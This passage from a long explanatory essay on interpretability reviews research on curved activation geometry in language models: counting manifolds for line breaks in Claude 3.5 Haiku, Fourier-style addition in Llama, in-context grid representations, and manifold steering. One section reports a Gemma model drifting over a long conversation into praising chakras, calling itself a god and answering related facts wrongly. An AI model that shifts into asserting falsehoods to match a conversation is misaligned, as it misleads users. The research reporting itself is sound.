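Longer prompts alone don't explain the movement, because it largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the labels among the examples. This control also raises doubts about the benchmark. The ideal observer counts labels and ignores the words, so shuffling the labels within a prompt shouldn't affect it. The models must have been responding to something other than the label counts. A match between labels and meanings can't be the whole explanation either, because the movement survived when random tokens replaced the sentiment words.

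The four models' predictions were also off by 0.23 to 0.44 bits on average. These errors are large for this task, where even eight identical labels would reduce the ideal entropy of the next label only from 1 bit to 0.70 bits.

In the most informative experiment, which followed the cuts at single layers of Pythia-410M, Agarwal and colleagues removed the uncertainty axis from the value vectors of five layers at once. The correlation between position on the axis and the model's entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.07, so the intervention destroyed the geometry. Yet the model's error on the sentiment task and its agreement with the ideal observer changed by less than 1 per cent. Removing a random axis preserved the geometry and improved the predictions.

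A weakness of this experiment is that the axis accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in entropy (a correlation of 0.27). The model may represent its uncertainty better in directions that the researchers didn't alter. But it could clearly learn from the examples without this axis.

Even if the model did need an uncertainty axis, the axis would contain very little of what the model has learned. A prediction split equally between Paris and Lyon has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does one split equally between 7 and 9. Position on the axis gives the degree of certainty but not the subject or the candidate answers. An uncertainty axis is therefore not the manifold of learned knowledge that Misra's argument about the limits of discovery requires.

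### New names for old structure

In the wind tunnels, researchers can test directly whether inference carries over to new symbols. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) hid a function in each sequence, either a rotation, which adds the same number to every input and wraps around at 16, or an arbitrary bijection. After one input-output pair, both kinds of function are still equally likely. If the second pair fits the same rotation, the probability of a rotation rises from 0.5 to 0.94, because an arbitrary bijection would fit by chance only 1 time in 15. A third matching pair raises it to 0.995.

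A small transformer learned to do this fairly well, with an error of 0.12 bits, when the tokens were the numbers themselves. It failed, with an error of 1.28 bits, when the numbers had new arbitrary names in every sequence, even though a header listed the names in order. A transformer 112 times larger also failed. Arbitrary names caused no problem when they stayed the same across sequences.

The transformer also handled new names well when the task was to recognise functions that undo themselves, so that f(f(x)) = x. A network can check this property by matching tokens, without arithmetic. Dalal and colleagues measured predictions here, not shapes, but the results suggest that the transformer's knowledge of rotations was tied to particular tokens, while its knowledge of self-undoing functions was general.

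### Familiar words on a grid

A prompt can give words new relationships in a large language model, on top of the meanings learned in training. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a 4-by-4 grid. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a random walk across the grid as a plain list of words. They averaged each word's activations at layer 26 over the latest 50 tokens and plotted the 16 averages with PCA. When the walk was long enough, the averages formed the same grid in the plot.

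To measure the change, they used the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ |hᵢ − hⱼ|²

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly, which Park and colleagues take as a sign that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict.

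They also tried the weekdays, which Llama already represents as a ring from training, and arranged them in a scrambled order on a new ring. The calendar ring stayed in the first two principal components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, Llama's predictions followed the scrambled order. Shapes learned in training can therefore coexist with shapes built for a single prompt.

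### A by-product of copying

Arditi (2026) offers a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. An induction circuit copies earlier patterns using two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads pass information from each token to the next, and induction heads use it to find what followed the current token earlier in the text. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so the circuit can predict a valid next step without a map of the grid.

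Llama 3.1 8B normally gave about 90 per cent of its probability to legal moves. This fell to about 40 per cent when Arditi switched off the 32 strongest induction heads, and to about 30 per cent when he switched off the 32 strongest previous-token heads. Switching off 32 random other heads only reduced it to about 85 per cent. In the PCA plot, the grid broke down without the previous-token heads but was still visible without the induction heads, so an intact grid wasn't enough for good predictions.

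A short calculation shows why these heads could produce the grid by themselves. If ten words on a ring each get a random vector of length 1 in a space with thousands of dimensions, the vectors are nearly perpendicular. Over many steps of a walk, a previous-token head roughly adds to each vector the average of its two neighbours' original vectors. This raises the cosine between neighbours to 0.67 and between words two steps apart to 0.17, while more distant words stay nearly perpendicular. Similarity then depends only on the gap between words, so PCA produces a ring, as it does for the months. Arditi got a clear 4-by-4 grid from random vectors after one round of this mixing.

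Arditi points out that the explanation is incomplete. Previous-token heads work from the beginning of the prompt, but the grid takes hundreds of tokens to appear. Noisy averages can't account for much of this delay, because Park and colleagues averaged over the same number of tokens for most of the walk. Copying pairs also doesn't easily explain Hosseini and colleagues' result on their harder grid task.

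In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) used walks that mixed two competing graphs, and concluded that neither copying nor a global map is a sufficient explanation. For intermediate mixtures, they found both graphs in the activations at once, in perpendicular sets of directions. Mixing each word with its neighbours from both graphs might also produce two overlapping maps, so this finding doesn't settle the matter.

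### Maps that the model can't use

Even if the grid starts out as a by-product, a model might still use it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They call a representation "inert" in a context if researchers can read it from the activations but it plays no causal role in the model's response.

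In one experiment, the walk was either the start of the model's own reply, so that the next word continued it directly, or part of the user's message, so that several formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The models reliably chose a legal next word in the first case but struggled in the second, even though their activations represented the grid equally well in both. Copying would explain the difference, because an induction circuit looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current token, and after the formatting tokens the current token is no longer a word from the grid.

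In the other experiment, the models had to apply a rule, not just make a legal move. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of the rule, such as replacing each word with the one two places below it on the grid, and then a new word to apply it to. On the 4-by-4 grid, the models were right about 40 per cent of the time for rules of one or two steps, and they did worse in most other versions. For a one-step rule, picking a neighbour at random from those seen in the walk would be right 33 per cent of the time.

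Some models got more than 75 per cent right when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so the rule itself wasn't the main obstacle. The grid was also less clear in the activations for the examples, where the model needed it, than it had been during the walk.

Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, models from 2025 that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. These did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Gemini solved the task almost perfectly when given explicit coordinates, so it struggled either to work out the grid from the walk or to use it afterwards. Newer models may do better.

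### A direction that carries over

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) found a case where a direction formed within a prompt does apply to several inputs. Models answered "left" or "right" to each of four nonsense words, such as "baf" and "teq", and received feedback on whether the answer earned a reward. From time to time, all the correct answers reversed without warning. A model that learned each word separately would then have to relearn all four, but one that inferred the reversal could change every answer after a single mistake.

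Llama and Qwen models showed this faster adaptation in some sessions, though in fewer than human participants did. To test whether the same direction represented the hidden context across conditions, Zeng and Wang trained a classifier to tell the two contexts apart under some conditions and tested it on others. The classifier worked better on the new conditions in sessions where the model had inferred the switch. Additional training that pushed the higher layers towards this geometry made such sessions 2.7 times as common.

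The claim of a repertoire lacks this kind of test. But this one covers only four nonsense words in one task, so it is far from showing that models use the same geometry for mathematics, fiction and conversation.

### Facts that change sides

A direction can also stop representing what researchers think it does within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with both possible answers and trained a linear probe to separate the factual answers from the false ones. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and it should answer everything wrongly. The false answers moved to the factual side of the probe. The probe had apparently been separating answers by whether they were appropriate for the model to give, and the appropriate answer is usually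 the true one.

They therefore trained a new probe on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, to find a direction that worked in both. This probe still failed in longer conversations. One was about whether the model was conscious, and in another the model praised the power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. The probe continued to classify general science questions correctly, but on questions about the topic of the conversation it classified false answers as factual. The model's own accuracy also fell, from 78 per cent to zero on questions about chakras but only from 99 to 95 per cent on general facts.

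The same changes occurred when the researchers replayed a conversation that another model had written. In a scripted argument between two models about consciousness, the representations switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role that the conversation suggests, and they doubt that its underlying beliefs have changed. They tested only a few conversations. The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and nearly absent in one with 4 billion.

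The geometry may be unchanged despite these results. The direction may represent what the current speaker would treat as true, in which case its meaning stays the same and the statements move along it. The stable position of the general facts fits this reading. The same direction would then serve in many contexts, and the researchers would only have mislabeled it. But steering along a direction sometimes had opposite effects on the model's answers at different points in a conversation, which suggests that a direction's meaning can also change. The steering experiments used activations from before the answer, while the probes used activations from the answer itself, so the steering results don't settle which reading is right for the probes.

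In both cases, researchers can't rely on a probe that works on isolated questions to tell whether a statement late in a conversation is true. Training on more contexts helps only with the kinds of change that those contexts include, as the opposite-day probe shows. Modell's curve of release dates came from isolated titles and the curve of means came from uniform lists of numbers, so researchers would also have to test both curves in the middle of a long conversation before relying on them there.

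## How can a model compute with a curved representation?

Finding a curve in a model's activations doesn't explain what the model does with it. The most complete explanation so far for a large language model covers a modest task, deciding where to break a line of text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, from the lengths of single tokens to the final prediction.

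### A line with room for eight more characters

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a maximum line width. To predict the next token in such text, a model has to work out when a line is full. A person can see the margin, but a model receives only a list of token numbers, which don't encode how many characters each token has.

One of the test prompts has a line width of 50 characters. Its last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", takes 9 more with the space before it and would bring the line to 51, so the right prediction is a line break. In another version, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46.

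The prompt doesn't include the line width, so Haiku has to infer it from the earlier lines. The first line has 49 characters and no room for "the", and the second has 47 and no room for "element". The width could be anything from 49 to 52, so no reader could be sure that "aluminum" doesn't fit. Haiku gave the line break a probability of 0.79.

For a larger test set, the researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and added new ones at widths from 15 to 150. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

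### From token lengths to a curve

The model's embedding of each token contains the token's length. Attention heads in the first two layers use these lengths to count the characters since the last line break. Attention takes a weighted average, not a sum, so each head estimates the count by using the previous line break as a default target. It attends only to the break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over a window of recent tokens. One head switches after about four tokens. The attention still on the break gives a rough number of tokens so far, which the head converts into characters at an average of about four per token. It then corrects this estimate if the tokens in its window are longer or shorter than average.

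As the count grows, the output of each first-layer head moves almost along a straight line, and mostly within one range of counts. This range differs between heads, so the sum of their outputs moves first in one head's direction and then in another's, and its path bends. Five heads in the first layer are enough to predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers give an R² of 0.97.

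Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components contained 95 per cent of the variance between these averages, which formed a curve that twists through all six dimensions. Ten features from a sparse dictionary, similar to a sparse autoencoder's, are each active along one stretch of the curve, and neighbouring stretches overlap. At "called", where the count is 42, two features are active, one for counts of about 35 to 55 and the other for about 45 to 65. The stretches get longer as the count rises.

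The researchers in this study started with probes alone and made little progress, because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They then found the features, and later the curve that explained them.

They then tested whether the model uses the curve. Removing the curve's subspace at one early layer greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. In a more precise test on the "aluminum" prompt, they replaced the average activation for a count of 42 with the average for another count *c*:

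a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They did this at three adjacent early layers for the last two tokens, and the probability of a line break changed with the new count. Changing only the six dimensions that contain the curve was enough to produce this effect. Haiku therefore uses the count subspace to predict line breaks. In contrast, Agarwal and colleagues could remove the entropy axis in Pythia-410M with almost no effect on the model's accuracy.

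### Why the curve bends and ripples

A straight line would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart, even though a linear probe recovers the count with an R² of 0.985. Activations are noisy, so the vectors for 41 and 42 have to be a certain distance apart. On a straight line, this spacing would put 150 very far from 1. Transformers rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer processes it, which would squeeze the counts at the far end of a long line back together.

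Suppose that all 150 counts have to stay within a distance of 1 from a central point. The distance between neighbours then depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement of 150 counts | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0.013 |
| One circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Three circles, which the counts go round once, twice and three times | 6 | 0.090 |
| A perpendicular direction for each count | 150 | 1.41 |

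With three circles, neighbours are almost seven times as far apart as on the line. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction separates neighbours much better, but it takes 150 dimensions to represent one number. It also puts 41 as far from 42 as from 150, so a small error in the count could have any effect.

Using few dimensions makes distant counts interfere with one another. On one circle, two counts become steadily less similar until they are on opposite sides. With the three circles in the table, the cosine between two counts is −0.44 when they are 30 apart, rises to 0.02 when they are 53 apart, and falls to −0.33 at 75. Gurnee and colleagues found this kind of rebound, which they call ringing, in Haiku's average activations, their probes and the ten features. It appears as ripples in a plot of the curve.

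The researchers explain the ripples by starting from an ideal arrangement in 150 dimensions, where each count resembles only its neighbours. The best approximation in a few dimensions keeps only the slowest waves, and a few slow waves can't add up to one narrow peak without smaller bumps on either side. The researchers also simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, each attracted to its neighbours and repelled by the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve.

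Smooth statistics in the training text can also produce sine waves, as they do for months, so the ripples alone don't prove that the model is trading dimensions for precision. But if it is making that trade, the ripples should get stronger as the count gets more precise. Over Haiku's first four layers, the similarity between neighbouring counts did become more sharply peaked while the side bumps grew.

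### Rotating one curve against another

The character count is useful only when compared with the line width. Haiku represents the width at the line-break tokens, on a second curve that gives the number of characters between each break and the previous one. Gurnee and colleagues didn't work out how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate. A few attention heads, which they call boundary heads, compare the count with the width.

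An attention head applies one matrix to the current token's activation to make a query and another to each earlier token's activation to make a key. The dot product of the two determines how much attention the earlier token gets. Suppose that the count *i* and the width *k* lie on matching circles, at angles of ωi and ωk. If the head's matrices rotate the count by a further ωδ, the score is

cos(ω(k − i − δ))

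The score is highest when exactly δ characters remain, whether the width is 60 or 140. If the two numbers were represented along a straight line, the matrices could only stretch or shift them, and their product would keep growing with both instead of peaking at a certain difference.

However, a single slow circle makes a poor detector. With a period of 150, its score 10 characters away from the peak is still 0.91 of the maximum. With the three circles from the table, the score there is 0.63, so the extra dimensions also sharpen the comparison. The shape of the ripples matters too, because a linear map can slide a combination of circles along itself but can't do this for most bendy curves, including those from the simulation. Haiku's curve is close to such a combination, since sine and cosine waves explain at most 10 per cent less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

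The boundary heads do rotate the curves in this way. Gurnee and colleagues report that in the residual stream, the directions for count and width have a cosine of at most about 0.25. After a boundary head's matrices act on them, the maximum cosine is close to 1, and each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no such pattern. The ripples also produce side bumps in the attention scores, but the softmax largely suppresses them.

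One boundary head can't measure the remaining space by itself. For example, the first one the researchers found gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. They correctly predicted that there would be others. Haiku uses sets of about three heads with different offsets, and their summed output forms an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions. As before, removing the two-dimensional subspace mainly harmed the prediction of line breaks, and changing the model's estimate of the remaining space changed whether it predicted a line break.

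### Will the next word fit?

Late in the network, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to predict. It stores these two numbers in nearly perpendicular sets of directions. If they shared a direction, 8 remaining characters and a word of 9 would give the same sum as 9 remaining characters and a word of 8, although only the first case requires a line break. In perpendicular directions, each pair of numbers has its own position, and a flat boundary where the two numbers are equal separates "break" from "continue". With 8 characters remaining, "aluminum" gives the pair (8, 9), on the "break" side, and "tin" gives (8, 4), on the "continue" side.

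Gurnee and colleagues took this boundary from the average activations and applied it to real text. Given one position where the line should break and one where it shouldn't, the boundary ranked them correctly 91 per cent of the time. Some of the errors arise because Haiku doesn't always predict the word that comes next.

This last step is the least complete part of the account. The boundary uses the length of the next token, but many words consist of several tokens, and the researchers don't know how the model handles them. They also compared Haiku's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without line breaks. The two distributions were quite different, so Haiku does more than shift probability to the line break from words that are too long to fit.

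### Distracting the counting heads

If this account is correct, anything that draws the counting heads away from the previous line break should disrupt the prediction. The researchers found that some of these heads also attend to the characters "@@". In git diffs, which list changes to code, this string marks a place where restarting the count might be useful. The researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line. This made the heads split their attention between "@@" and the previous line break, and it disrupted Haiku's prediction of a new break.

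As a control, they tried 180 pairs of characters in the same positions. Most had a moderate effect, and the line break usually remained the most likely prediction. The few pairs that greatly lowered its probability were mostly code-related or separators, such as ">>" and "||". The drop was larger for pairs that drew more attention away from the earlier line break. Inserting "@@" also misled the model when it was asked directly which of two pieces of text was longer.

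Predicting a new error from a proposed mechanism is a demanding test of that mechanism. But code symbols could also affect the model's prediction in other ways, such as by making the passage look less like wrapped prose. The link with attention makes this less likely to be the full explanation, though that link is only a correlation.

### The same curve in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on it. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same curve in open models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents to a width of 150 and trained a linear probe for the count at each layer. They also measured how often the model's top prediction was a line break where one belonged.

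| Model | Best layer for the probe | Probe R² | Line breaks predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 62.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 3 | 0.74 | 36.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 6 | 0.72 | 63.8 |

GPT-2 did badly on both measures. Its best R² was 0.36, and its four sizes predicted only 12 to 20 per cent of the breaks. The largest GPT-2 is several times the size of Pythia-410M, so size doesn't explain the poor results. Sinii and Balagansky suspect the cause is the training data, which may have contained less wrapped text.

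The count was about equally easy to recover from both Pythia models, yet the larger one predicted far more of the breaks. This suggests that a readable count isn't enough to predict them. The smaller model may lack a later step, such as comparing the count with the width.

Some details differed from those in Haiku. In every open model, the probe worked best at a layer beyond the first two, sometimes much later. Three principal components contained 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in the stronger models, and the next three, which formed a clear twist in Haiku, were less regular. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, the curve made one turn in about 155 characters, close to the line width. PCA tends to find slow waves that span whatever range the researcher analyses, so this match isn't strong evidence of a special counting mechanism. Sinii and Balagansky didn't intervene on the curve or look for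 boundary heads.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran the missing intervention on Llama 3.1 8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. Removing the three main dimensions of the curve at layer 5 sharply increased the model's error in placing line breaks, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. The count curve therefore has a causal role in at least one open model, though this test doesn't cover how the model compares the count with the line width.

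They also tried to improve the model by training a small set of additional weights to move its activations towards a perfect helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. But when they copied only the improved helix back into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so most of the benefit must have come from changes outside the three dimensions they were training. Ordinary training also produced the better model while hardly changing how well the activations fitted a helix (the R² rose from 0.69 to 0.73, compared with 0.93 after the helix training). The imperfect fit was evidently not the main limit on Llama's performance.

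### Adding on circles

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. A model with a ring of months could instead rotate halfway round it, much as a boundary head rotates the count.

The addition takes place at layer 18, on the last token of the question. The researchers could find the answer's position on the ring of months only from about layer 22 onward, which is too late for the ring to have produced the sum. The model's mistakes also count against rotation, because on a ring, going past December would be no harder than staying within the same calendar year. For offsets of up to 24 months, Llama was always right when the answer fell in the same calendar year, but only 55 per cent of the time when it fell in a later year.

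The best evidence comes from moving activations between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation for "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February". Copying from a question about months into an addition problem produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 per cent of the time. The sum was often correct even when Llama had named the wrong month. For "twenty months after October", for instance, the model could compute 30 but fail to convert it to June.

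Llama represents each number by its positions on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, like the circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J. To add two numbers, it has to add their angles on every circle. Take 6 + 8 as an example. On the circle with period 10, 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288. These add up to 504 degrees, which is 144 after a full turn, the position of 4, so the sum must end in 4. On the circle with period 20, the angles are 108 and 144 degrees, which add up to 252, the position of 14. This leaves 14, 34, 54 and so on. The circles with longer periods then rule out the larger candidates.

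The fast circles separate neighbouring numbers, as the ripples in the count curve do. 13 and 14 are easy to confuse on the circle with period 100, where they are only 3.6 degrees apart, but they are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. When Feucht and colleagues switched off two neurons that handle odd and even numbers, some of the probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

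A boundary head rotates by a fixed amount, which a matrix can do, but adding two variable angles requires multiplication:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Llama's feedforward networks can multiply. Each of their neurons computes two values from the activation, and the product of these values determines how far the neuron pushes the activation in a fixed direction. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons at layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's neurons, that do most of the adding. In about 17 of them, when the task involves hours, one value depends mainly on the starting time and the other on the number of hours to add. The neurons approximate the formula. Each responds to certain combinations of inputs, and their combined pushes point to roughly the right angle on each circle.

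Switching off the 28 neurons reduced Llama's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent. Switching off all the other neurons in that layer's feedforward network instead reduced it only to 86 per cent, and most of the additional errors involved large numbers. On calculations with months, with offsets of up to a year, accuracy fell from 81 to 37 per cent without the 28 neurons and only to 78 per cent without the others.

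Other models may divide the computation differently between layers. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) also reports components with periods of 2, 5 and 10, but in that study attention layers did most of the exact computation on these circles, while the feedforward layers mainly estimated the size of the answer.

The account of Llama has gaps too. Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size to change the model's answer by moving the sum along them, and even this failed for some prompts. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* acknowledges that this part of the evidence is incomplete. The numbering of the weekdays is also inconsistent, since one experiment works best if Monday is 5 and another if Saturday is 0. Nobody has explained how later layers turn 14 into February.

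That last step may explain a second result from Todd and colleagues. On a harder months test, with sums of up to 96, training Llama only to sharpen the circles for the two inputs raised its accuracy from 36 to 73 per cent, about the same as ordinary training (72 per cent). But copying just the sharpened circles into the original model raised accuracy only to 37 per cent. If the original model often gets the right sum but fails to convert it to a month, cleaner inputs to the addition wouldn't help much.

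Haiku and Llama each use a curved representation in an algorithm. But both algorithms handle single numbers, which have a natural order and which researchers can vary exactly. Gurnee and colleagues also chose a task that Haiku does well, because they expected such tasks to have cleaner mechanisms. Within that task, they found a geometric explanation only for the numerical steps. They used individual features, with no curve, to describe how Haiku comes to expect the word "aluminum".

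## Does the shape of the representation cause the prediction?

Llama 3.1 8B represents the months in a ring but adds them as ordinary numbers, so a model's representation can have a shape that the model doesn't use in its computation. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, by Daniel Wurgaft, Can Rager and colleagues at Goodfire, makes the most direct case that such shapes still matter. The researchers moved Llama's state along a fitted curve and along a straight line, and compared the resulting predictions. They conclude that activations and outputs share one geometry, and that anyone who wants to control a model should look for the right geometry instead of the right direction.

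### Two curves for the same answers

The main experiments use addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is two days after Monday?" The state is Llama's activation at the question's last token in layer 28 of 32, just before the model answers.

To fit the activation manifold, the researchers used PCA to reduce the activations from 4,096 dimensions to 64. They then averaged the activations for all questions with the same correct answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards the average for Wednesday. They drew a cubic spline through these averages, which forms a closed loop for weekdays and months and an open curve for letters and ages.

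The behaviour manifold is a similar curve through Llama's predictions. For each question, the researchers recorded the probability of each weekday and put the rest in a category called "other". They averaged these distributions by correct answer and took the square root of every probability. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the square roots give a point on a sphere of radius 1. The straight-line distance between two such points, divided by √2, is the Hellinger distance:

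d(p, q) = √(1 − Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ))

The Hellinger distance is 0 between identical distributions and 1 between distributions with no outcome in common. Suppose a model always gives the right day a probability of 0.8 and each of its neighbours 0.1. The distance from the prediction for Monday is then 0.66 to the prediction for Tuesday, 0.95 to Wednesday's and 1 to Thursday's. Predictions for neighbouring days are closest, so the predictions form a ring. Wurgaft and colleagues found such a ring in Llama's outputs.

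They then measured the distance along the behaviour curve between pairs of points and compared it with two distances between the corresponding activations. The table gives the correlations.

| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

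The researchers describe the two curves as approximately isometric, meaning that distances on one are roughly proportional to distances on the other. But curves with different shapes can also produce high correlations. Distance along a curve is a sum of steps, so the distances will be roughly proportional if both curves pass through the ages in the same order and the steps on each are roughly even.

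The low correlations are also weak evidence against straight lines, because they compare straight-line distances in one space with distances along a curve in the other. If the predictions for 91 ages were as concentrated as in the weekday example, nearly all pairs of ages would have the maximum Hellinger distance of 1. These straight-line distances would have a correlation of only 0.24 with distances along the predictions' own curve. A fairer test would use straight-line distances in both spaces.

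### From Monday to Thursday

Steering gives stronger evidence because it changes the state and observes the result. Let h₀ and h₁ be the average activations for two answers, and u₀ and u₁ their positions on the curve. The function s turns a position on the curve into an activation. As t goes from 0 to 1, the two methods follow the paths

linear steering: h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

manifold steering: h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

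The researchers took 50 points along each path, replaced the model's activation with each one, and averaged the predictions over 16 questions. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, which passes close to the centre of the ring, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of some straight paths, "other" was more probable than any single answer.

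Wurgaft and colleagues measured how natural a path's predictions are using the Bhattacharyya distance, −log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ), which is 0 for identical distributions. They took the distance from each prediction to the nearest point on the behaviour curve and called the sum of the 50 values the energy. For weekdays, the energy was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line. It was 0.36 and 1.09 for months, 2.42 and 6.95 for letters, and 5.21 and 13.49 for ages. On average, the line's energy was 2.8 times the curve's.

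The measure assumes that natural predictions lie on the behaviour curve, which the researchers fitted only to averages for questions with one correct answer. After a sentence saying that a meeting is on either Monday or Thursday, an even split between the two would be the right prediction. Yet if single answers are as concentrated as in the example above, this split is about 0.35 from the curve. By comparison, the straight paths between weekdays averaged only 0.019 per point, so most of their predictions were close to natural. A jump from Monday to Thursday is unnatural for someone turning a dial through the week, but it may be a sensible way to move belief from one candidate to the other. (The wide predictions under straight-line steering of number lists raised the same problem.)

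The two methods also differed in how much of the activation they replaced. Manifold steering replaced only the 64 components that contain the curve and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. Linear steering replaced the whole activation with a point between two averages, which erased everything specific to the prompt. Linear steering usually adds a vector to the prompt's own activation, so this baseline removes more information than usual. Some of manifold steering's advantage could come from overwriting less.

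Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (*Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, 2026) confined both paths to the 64 dimensions and reran the four tasks on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The two paths' energies then differed by at most about 12 per cent, and the line did slightly better for months and ages. But neither path changed this model's predictions much. At the end of a path between weekdays, the target day's probability averaged only 0.05. The rerun therefore can't show that lines are as good as curves. That would require a comparison in which both methods change the same components and reach their targets.

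### Working backwards from the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose 20 evenly spaced predictions along the behaviour curve and searched for activations that would make Llama produce them. The search started from a straight line and adjusted ten control points in 32 dimensions, without using any information about the shape of the activation curve.

The path it found still bent towards that curve. The recovered paths followed the curve with an R² of 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for the straight lines. The researchers take this as evidence that the link between the two geometries holds in both directions.

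The result is informative, but it is partly due to the choice of target. A search for a state that makes Llama answer "Tuesday" is likely to end near the average state for Tuesday. The behaviour curve from Monday to Thursday passes through Tuesday and Wednesday, so a successful search will probably pass near the average states for those days.

A variation on the car experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers looked for the shortest route between two output distributions, without requiring it to stay near the behaviour curve, the recovered path left the activation curve. Oozeer and colleagues found something similar with a method that learns paths from distances between outputs and isn't given the order of the answers. When the answers were ages, this method moved Llama to the target more strongly than the spline did, but it passed through only 14 per cent of the ages in between,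 compared with 95 per cent for the spline.

### Grids, a cylinder and a car

The same study extends the method to two-dimensional shapes. Following Park and colleagues, the researchers gave Llama random walks 2,048 words long, here on a 5-by-5 grid or a 9-by-9 cylinder. They used the known coordinates to fit a smooth sheet to the average activations for each position. Distances along this sheet correlated at 0.99 with distances along the corresponding sheet of predictions, for both the grid and the cylinder. The correlations for straight-line distances were 0.90 for the grid and 0.81 for the cylinder.

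Steering along one coordinate of the grid moved the predictions vertically while barely changing them horizontally, and steering along the other did the opposite. Because these relations between words exist only in the prompt, the researchers argue that the geometry of the activations must constrain the output, however that geometry arose. But they steered at the end of the walk, where the model only had to name a neighbouring word. Lepori and colleagues had found that other models struggle to use such a grid for anything beyond naming neighbours.

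Another experiment, on Llama 3.1 70B, used weekday questions that involved adding as many as 20 days. Grouped by the size of the number added, the activations formed a series of circles stacked into a curved cylinder. Steering around a circle still moved the predictions through the days in order, but they were more spread out on the circles for larger numbers. Position along the length of the cylinder therefore corresponds to how uncertain the prediction is.

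For the small network that predicts images of a car in a valley, the match between the two curves is weaker evidence than the steering experiment. The network outputs an image, not a probability for each position, so the researchers had to construct the probabilities. They gave a higher probability to points on the activation curve that were nearer to the network's activation. The correlation of 0.99 between distances on the two curves is therefore largely a result of this method. The images from the steering experiment are independent evidence.

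### Earlier layers

Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* presents the match as striking because a path through activation space could have produced messy, unrelated changes in the output. Such changes are least likely close to the output, where similar activations give similar predictions, so a ring of activations can easily give a ring of predictions. Wurgaft and colleagues did all their steering of the 8B model at layer 28, a late layer chosen so that the geometry would be "fully computed". Only a few layers remain after it that could distort the ring.

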